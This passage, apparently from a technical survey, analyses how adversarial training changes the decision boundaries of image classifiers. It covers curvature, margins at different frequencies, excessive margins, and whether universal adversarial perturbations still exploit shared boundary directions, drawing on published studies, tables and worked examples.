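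Some defences only appear to work, because they make gradients useless to the attacker without moving the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for this by attacking the WideResNet with 100 steps, which lowered its accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. An attack that uses no gradients was weaker, leaving accuracy at 44.5%.

They conclude that lower curvature drives the robustness of adversarially trained networks and is not a by-product. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that training for low loss curvature is enough to produce most of the robustness. The curvature penalty may also shorten the gradient, which would lengthen the margin in the same formula. They suggest that the remaining gap in robustness comes from either effects that a quadratic approximation misses or poorly chosen settings.

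Later work has controlled curvature through the network's design. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent the overfitting common in adversarial training. (An activation function is the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input.) *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calculates an upper limit on a network's curvature from the limits for its layers, and uses it to certify a radius around an image within which the label cannot change. This radius is a lower bound on the margin.

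### Margins at low and high frequencies

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues repeated their measurements by frequency on adversarially trained networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ImageNet network was a ResNet-50 trained on images altered by up to 3 in l2 norm. It classified 57.9% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 76.2% for the naturally trained version.

Adversarially trained networks had significantly larger margins than naturally trained ones, and the increase was largest at high frequencies on all three datasets. This is surprising for two reasons. The naturally trained ImageNet network's margins at high frequencies were already much larger than the perturbations used in adversarial training, and the perturbations generated while training the CIFAR-10 network had hardly any high-frequency content.

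If the boundary is flat, a small turn of its normal is enough to increase the distance much more at high frequencies than at low ones. Suppose the margin is 1 and the high-frequency part of the unit normal has length 0.1. A perturbation made only of high frequencies then needs a length of at least 1/0.1 = 10 to reach the boundary. If training triples the margin and reduces the high-frequency part of the normal to 0.02, that distance becomes 3/0.02 = 150. At low frequencies, which contain nearly all of the normal, the distance only rises from about 1 to about 3.

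The CIFAR-10 results suggest that adversarial training changed the direction of the boundary normals. Before it, margins were fairly even across frequencies, and scaling them all by one factor would have kept them even. Instead, the high-frequency margins grew most, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the network no longer uses class information in fine detail. They interpret this as the same effect they found in artificial data, where moving the training points slightly along one direction made the network stop responding to a different one.

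When the researchers swapped low and high frequencies in every image, the long margins after adversarial training moved to the low frequencies, so the position of these margins depends on the data. The architecture also has some influence. Three networks adversarially trained on swapped CIFAR-10 images were 12 to 15 percentage points less accurate under attack than the same architectures trained on normal images. With natural training, the swap lowered accuracy by only about two points. The researchers had not tuned the training settings for the swapped images, which may account for part of the gap.

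A few altered images can move the boundary locally. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues took a naturally trained ResNet-18, replaced 100 of its CIFAR-10 training images with adversarial versions made with DeepFool, kept the correct labels, and trained the network further. Around those 100 images, the boundary moved far away along the original adversarial direction. It moved much less around 1,000 unmodified training images, and test accuracy stayed at 90%. Adversarial training of the whole network has a wider effect and increased the margins of training and test images by similar amounts.

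### More margin than necessary

A large margin can reduce accuracy if the boundary moves so far from one class that images of another class fall on the wrong side. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) attribute part of the accuracy lost in adversarial training to this effect. They examined how the boundary changes during training and found that the margin grows more than necessary along certain adversarial directions.

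Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's remedy for the extra margin adds training examples with deliberately wrong labels. These examples presumably keep the boundary from moving past them. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report a notable gain in accuracy with no loss of robustness, which suggests that at least some of the extra margin was unnecessary.

*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) links excessive margins to the size of the changes that training permits. As this size grows, more images acquire excessive margins, especially those near the boundary, whose altered versions end up among natural images of another class. For example, if a cat image and a dog image are 1.5 apart in pixel space and training permits changes of length up to 1, both can be altered into the same points in the middle of the line between them. No boundary can then give every altered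 version its correct label.

Adversarial training can produce uneven margins. Paiton and colleagues' ResNet-50 was trained to have a margin of 0.5 around every image. The shortest perturbation that the search found was longer than 1.0 for 40 of the 100 test images, but no longer than 0.5 for 28. A margin above 0.5 is harmless if no image of another class lies in the extra space, so these counts alone do not show how much of the network's lost accuracy comes from excessive margins.

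## Do images still share boundary directions after adversarial training?

Adversarial training moves the boundary away from most images and flattens it, but this doesn't determine whether the boundaries near different images still share directions. If training only moved each piece of the boundary straight away from the nearby image, it would increase every margin without changing the direction of any normal. A single perturbation could then still fool the classifier on most images if it were long enough. The evidence consists of one singular-value analysis on handwritten digits and several tests of adversarially trained networks against universal perturbations.

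### Training on universal perturbations

In their 2016 paper, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to defend VGG-F against universal perturbations by training it on them. They computed ten universal perturbations for the network and trained it for five more epochs, adding one of the ten to each training image with a probability of one half. They scaled the perturbation to the smallest size that changed the image's label. They then computed a new universal perturbation for the retrained network, with the usual l-infinity norm of 10. It fooled the network on 76.2% of the validation images, compared with 93.7% before the extra training. After a second round with ten new perturbations, the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

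A shared subspace with many usable directions would produce this result. Suppose each normal spreads its squared length evenly over 100 shared directions, and the extra training makes the network completely insensitive to ten of them. The other 90 still contain 90% of the squared length, so the margins grow by only about 5%, and a new search can build a universal perturbation from them. The researchers had already found five almost perpendicular universal perturbations for GoogLeNet, so there is often more than one.

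Repeating the procedure may not help either, because a network that trains only on the newest perturbations can become sensitive to the old ones again. In 2018, Perolat and colleagues proposed a defence that keeps all earlier perturbations in the training pool. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen tested both defences on CIFAR-10 in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018). At the same accuracy on unaltered images, both gave less protection than ordinary adversarial training, which computes a new perturbation for every image at every step.

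Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, explain the small improvement differently. They expect a network that trains on fixed perturbations to resist only those perturbations. The two explanations are compatible, since resisting only ten patterns would be enough if no others existed. The experiment can't show whether the new perturbation used existing directions or ones created by the extra training. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues would have had to compare the matrix N, whose columns are the unit normals near different images, before and after the extra training.

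### Singular values on MNIST

Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) tested shared directions most directly, in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST to 99.3% accuracy, computed an adversarial perturbation for each test image and made these the columns of a matrix P, much like N. The singular values of P fell quickly. Random vectors from the subspace spanned by the first five singular vectors fooled the network on an average of 36% of images that had not contributed to P. The researchers report a fooling rate of 8% to 10% for an ordinary random perturbation.

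Gupta and colleagues repeated the analysis on an adversarially trained MNIST network. The singular values fell more slowly, and random vectors from the top five directions fooled the network on only 1.7% of images. They conclude that the perturbations of different images no longer share directions, and that a single vector therefore can't fool the network on a large share of images.

The fall to 1.7% is too large for this explanation alone. If the normals had become completely unrelated but the margins had stayed the same, a vector from the five directions would do about as well as a random vector, at 8% to 10%. The measured rate is much lower, so the margins have probably grown too.

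### How longer margins lower the fooling rate

Longer margins can lower the fooling rate a great deal even if no normal changes direction. Suppose each image has one flat boundary, all the margins are equal, and all the normals lie in the five-dimensional subspace. The perturbation is a random vector in that subspace with a fixed l2 length. Let c be the margin divided by this length. For c up to 1, the vector fools the network on an average share of

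1/2 − 3c/4 + c³/4

of the images. If c is greater than 1, the vector is too short to reach any boundary. A value of c = 0.189 gives the 36% that Gupta and colleagues measured on the naturally trained network. The table shows what happens when the margins grow from there.

| Margins, relative to the start | c | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 12% |
| 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.6% |
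| 6 | 1.13 | 0% |

Tripling the margins cuts the fooling rate by two thirds, and increasing them by a factor of 4.5 is enough to produce the measured drop. The normals are the same in every row, so the singular values of N are also the same.

Gupta and colleagues don't report margins, so it is unclear which row applies to their network. Mickisch and colleagues found that adversarial training nearly doubled the average l2 margin on MNIST. In this model, that increase would lower the rate only to 23%. But their networks and training differed from those of Gupta and colleagues, and the vectors in the test had an l-infinity limit, not a fixed l2 length.

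The theory of Dohmatob and colleagues separates the effect of short margins from that of gradient alignment with a shared subspace. Their lower bound on a subspace's fooling rate is the share of images with short margins, minus the share whose gradients lie too little within the subspace and the share whose gradients are too weak. A separate theorem on alignment shows that if the top k directions contain a share s of the average squared length of the unit gradients, then at most (1 − s)/(1 − α²) of the images have an alignment below α. For s = 0.8 and α = 0.5, this is at most 27% of the images. This theorem does not involve margins, so the decay of the singular values is better evidence about shared directions than the fooling rate.

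### Problems with the MNIST singular values

The slower decay on MNIST is still hard to interpret, because Gupta and colleagues computed the columns of P with the fast gradient sign method, so they are not normals. This method raises or lowers every pixel by the same amount, depending only on the sign of the loss gradient at that pixel. Suppose that 100 of the 784 pixels have large gradients with the same signs for every image, while the other 684 have gradients a hundredth as large with random signs. The gradients of two images then have a cosine above 0.999, but their sign vectors have an average cosine of only 0.13. If adversarial training made the gradients more concentrated in this way, the singular values of P would fall more slowly even if the normals stayed aligned.

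MNIST poses another problem because its digits are nearly black and white. A network could round each pixel to black or white before using it. On a purely black-and-white digit, this would cancel every change smaller than half the pixel range, whatever its direction. Gupta and colleagues use a limit of 0.3 for MNIST, well below half. The gradient of such a network would be zero at nearly every image, so its sign would carry no information about the boundary. The adversarially trained network may not have learned to round pixels, but the possibility makes MNIST a poor guide to photographs, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

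Gupta and colleagues also tested whether a single flat surface fits the boundary between two digits. They moved from an image towards its adversarial version until the two labels tied, collected these points for many images, and fitted a flat surface to them. They measured the fit with the predicted R², which is 1 if the surface predicts the points perfectly. In the naturally trained network, 38 of 81 pairs of labels scored at least 0.9. In the adversarially trained network, no pair scored that high, and most scores were close to zero.

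They take this as evidence that the boundary is no longer linear after adversarial training. This is compatible with the flatter boundary that Paiton and colleagues measured at single points, because the fit depends on whether points near many images lie on one plane. A large circle, for example, bends only slightly at each point, but no straight line fits the whole of it. The boundary can therefore become flatter near each image while its normals vary more between images, as Gupta and colleagues believe.

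This supports their conclusion somewhat without relying on a fooling rate. However, a flat surface in 784 dimensions has 784 free parameters, so a reliable fit needs many points. The one-step attack should succeed less often on the adversarially trained network, which would leave fewer boundary points to fit. Gupta and colleagues don't report how many points they had for each pair.

### Universal perturbations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

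Adversarial training should protect a network against universal perturbations even if the normals remain aligned. A universal perturbation of size ε is one of the changes that the training allows for every image, so if the network labels every image correctly under all allowed changes, no universal perturbation of that size can change a label. Mummadi and colleagues express this as an inequality, in which the average loss under the worst universal perturbation is at most the average loss when each image has its own worst perturbation.

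Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, train networks directly against universal perturbations. They keep a single perturbation δ throughout training, and alternate between adjusting the network's parameters to lower the loss on images with δ added and changing δ to raise that loss. δ therefore changes along with the network, unlike the ten fixed perturbations of 2016. The table compares WideResNets trained differently on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give their accuracy under perturbations with an l-infinity norm of up to 8 on the 255 scale.

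| Training | Unaltered images | One universal perturbation | Separate perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 87.25% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
| Universal adversarial | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

A universal perturbation lowers the adversarially trained network's accuracy by only about one percentage point, compared with 86 for the naturally trained one. Its images may still share directions, because a universal perturbation normally has to be several times larger than a perturbation for one image. Shafahi and colleagues note that on ImageNet, perturbations of size 2 are often enough to do considerable damage when each image gets its own, whereas studies of universal perturbations use size 10. In the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, about half of the correctly classified images keep their labels even when each gets its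 own perturbation of size 8. A universal perturbation of the same size would probably fail even if the boundary normals were as closely related as before adversarial training.

The universally trained network is more informative. Perturbations of size 8 computed separately for each image still lower its accuracy by 76 points, so the boundary is within 8 of most images, but a universal perturbation of the same size lowers it by less than two points. A network can therefore resist universal perturbations even when most images are close to its boundary. The normals need not have become less alike, though, because the margins may have grown several times over without exceeding 8.

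On ImageNet, universal training raised AlexNet's accuracy under a universal perturbation of size 10 from 3.9% to 42.0%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 56.4% to 49.5%. It raised a ResNet-101's accuracy under universal perturbations from 7.23% to 74.43%. Shafahi and colleagues could not compare these networks with one given ordinary adversarial training, because no ImageNet network at the time could resist perturbations of that size made separately for each image.

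The true worst-case accuracies may be lower than all of these, because the search for a universal perturbation may have missed a more effective one, as the 2016 algorithm did on naturally trained networks.

### How large a universal perturbation has to be

Mummadi and colleagues measured the smallest l-infinity size at which their search found a single perturbation that made a network misclassify at least 75% of images. This measure is more useful than accuracy at a fixed size because it also covers perturbations larger than those used in training.

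They compared ordinary adversarial training with shared adversarial training, a variant that divides each batch of training images into groups and computes one perturbation per group. With one image per group, this is the same as ordinary adversarial training. As the groups grow, each perturbation has to work on more images, so it becomes more like a universal one. They also capped each image's loss when computing the perturbation, because otherwise the perturbation could raise the average loss by making the network extremely confident in wrong labels for a few images.

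| Network and training | Accuracy | Universal size needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, natural | 93.25% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, size 4 | 89.70% | 38.1 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial, size 8 | 85.44% | 42.3 |
| CIFAR-10, shared in groups of 64, size 14 | 89.94% | 44.1 |
| ImageNet subset, natural | 77.57% | 8.4 |
| ImageNet subset, adversarial, size 4 | 71.84% | 23.9 |
| ImageNet subset, shared in groups of 32, size 10 | 72.74% | 25.6 |

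The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-20, and the ImageNet network is a WideResNet for 200 of the thousand classes. Universal perturbations still exist after ordinary adversarial training, but on both datasets they must be nearly three times as large. At similar accuracy, shared training raises the required size a little further.

The individual numbers are noisy. When the researchers increased the training perturbation size on CIFAR-10 from 22 to 26 and kept the other settings fixed, the size of the universal perturbation needed fell from 93.3 to 63.8, although stronger training should have raised it.

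Large universal perturbations are also weaker evidence of shared boundary directions. In the examples for the most strongly trained CIFAR-10 networks, the perturbation hides the cat so completely that a person could not label the picture either. A pattern that covers the picture will change most labels whether or not the boundary normals near different images are related.

### Comparing universal and per-image sizes

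One way to account for longer margins is to divide the size of the universal perturbation by the size needed when each image gets its own perturbation. If training lengthened every margin by the same factor and left the boundary's shape otherwise unchanged, both sizes would grow by that factor and the ratio would stay the same. If images stopped sharing directions, the universal perturbation would have to grow by a larger factor than the individual ones, and the ratio would rise.

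Mummadi and colleagues report both sizes for a different task, semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. They used Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, and looked for perturbations that made the network output the labels of one particular scene instead. They counted an attack as successful if, on average, at least 95% of the pixels received the target labels. The table's per-image size for natural training is calculated from their statement that adversarial training made it four times larger.

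| Training | Per-image size | Universal size | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | about 2.8 | 19.9 | about 7 |
| Adversarial | 11 | 62.5 | 5.7 |
| Shared adversarial | 5.9 | 111.7 | 18.9 |

After ordinary adversarial training, the universal perturbation is about three times as large as before, while the perturbations it is compared with are four times as large. The ratio of the first to the second is therefore slightly lower than for the naturally trained network. On this measure, adversarial training did not make the sensitive directions of different images less alike, whereas Gupta and colleagues concluded that it did for MNIST.

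Shared adversarial training raised the ratio to almost 19. Mummadi and colleagues explain this by noting that a perturbation can add patterns from the target scene or weaken patterns already in the image, such as the edges of a window sill. A universal perturbation can only add patterns, because the attacker doesn't know which image it will be applied to. Shared training therefore mainly teaches the network to resist added patterns, and leaves it more exposed to perturbations that weaken existing ones. Geometrically, it seems to reduce the sensitivity that images share more than the sensitivity specific to each image.

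The comparison has several weaknesses. Shared training used perturbations of up to 30, while ordinary adversarial training used 8, so the two differed in perturbation size as well as in how many images had to share a perturbation. The researchers measured the universal sizes on only 16 test photographs, and all the sizes are upper bounds. The segmentation network also makes about half a million decisions per image, so even a perturbation for a single image has to change many labels at once. The ratios may be quite different for a classifier that gives each image one label.

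### Changes in appearance and in the predicted labels

Universal perturbations become easier to see after adversarial training. Mummadi and colleagues describe the perturbations for the naturally trained CIFAR-10 network as barely visible, fine-grained noise. Those for adversarially trained networks are plainly visible and more structured, and they begin to resemble objects after training with large perturbations. In the segmentation experiment, the perturbation for the network with shared training shows recognizable parts of the target street.

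Shafahi and colleagues describe nearly the opposite change. Their perturbations for naturally trained networks have geometric textures and checkerboard patterns, which largely disappear after strong adversarial training. Part of the disagreement may come from the method used to find the perturbations. On a single naturally trained network, they obtained noisy perturbations with plain gradient steps and regular patterns with steps that rescale the gradient. The patterns therefore do not reliably show which directions images share.

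Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training lengthens margins most at high frequencies, which would fit a shift towards smooth, object-like patterns. But on the ImageNet subset, Mummadi and colleagues still found fine-grained noise after ordinary adversarial training. The patterns became much smoother only after shared training with larger perturbations.

Adversarial training also changes which wrong labels the altered images get. On the ImageNet subset, the naturally trained network gave the same wrong label to almost every image with a universal perturbation, although the search for the perturbation had no target label. After ordinary or shared adversarial training, the wrong labels were much more varied, so universal perturbations can no longer work mainly by raising one label's score for every image. Mummadi and colleagues recommend running the experiments of Jetley and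 colleagues again on adversarially trained networks, to see whether the directions that separate the classes are still the vulnerable ones.

### Measurements on newer networks

Since 2024, research on universal perturbations has focused on attacks. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) use a public CLIP model to build one perturbation that steers images towards a chosen label, without access to the network under attack or its training data. For networks with normal training, they report success rates of up to 99.4% on CIFAR-10 and 85.1% on ImageNet. On an adversarially trained network, longer margins alone could lower the success rate.

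*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) comes closer to the 2016 analysis. As a baseline for attacks that search within a subspace, it uses a subspace made from the main directions of the gradients of 9,000 images. All the gradients come from one DenseNet-121. They show which directions are useful for attacking other networks, but not whether an adversarially trained network's own gradients share directions.

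No known study has repeated the singular-value analysis on adversarially trained networks that classify photographs, or measured whether the boundaries of such networks curve in the same directions for different images. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature in such a network but did not compare the directions of curvature across images.
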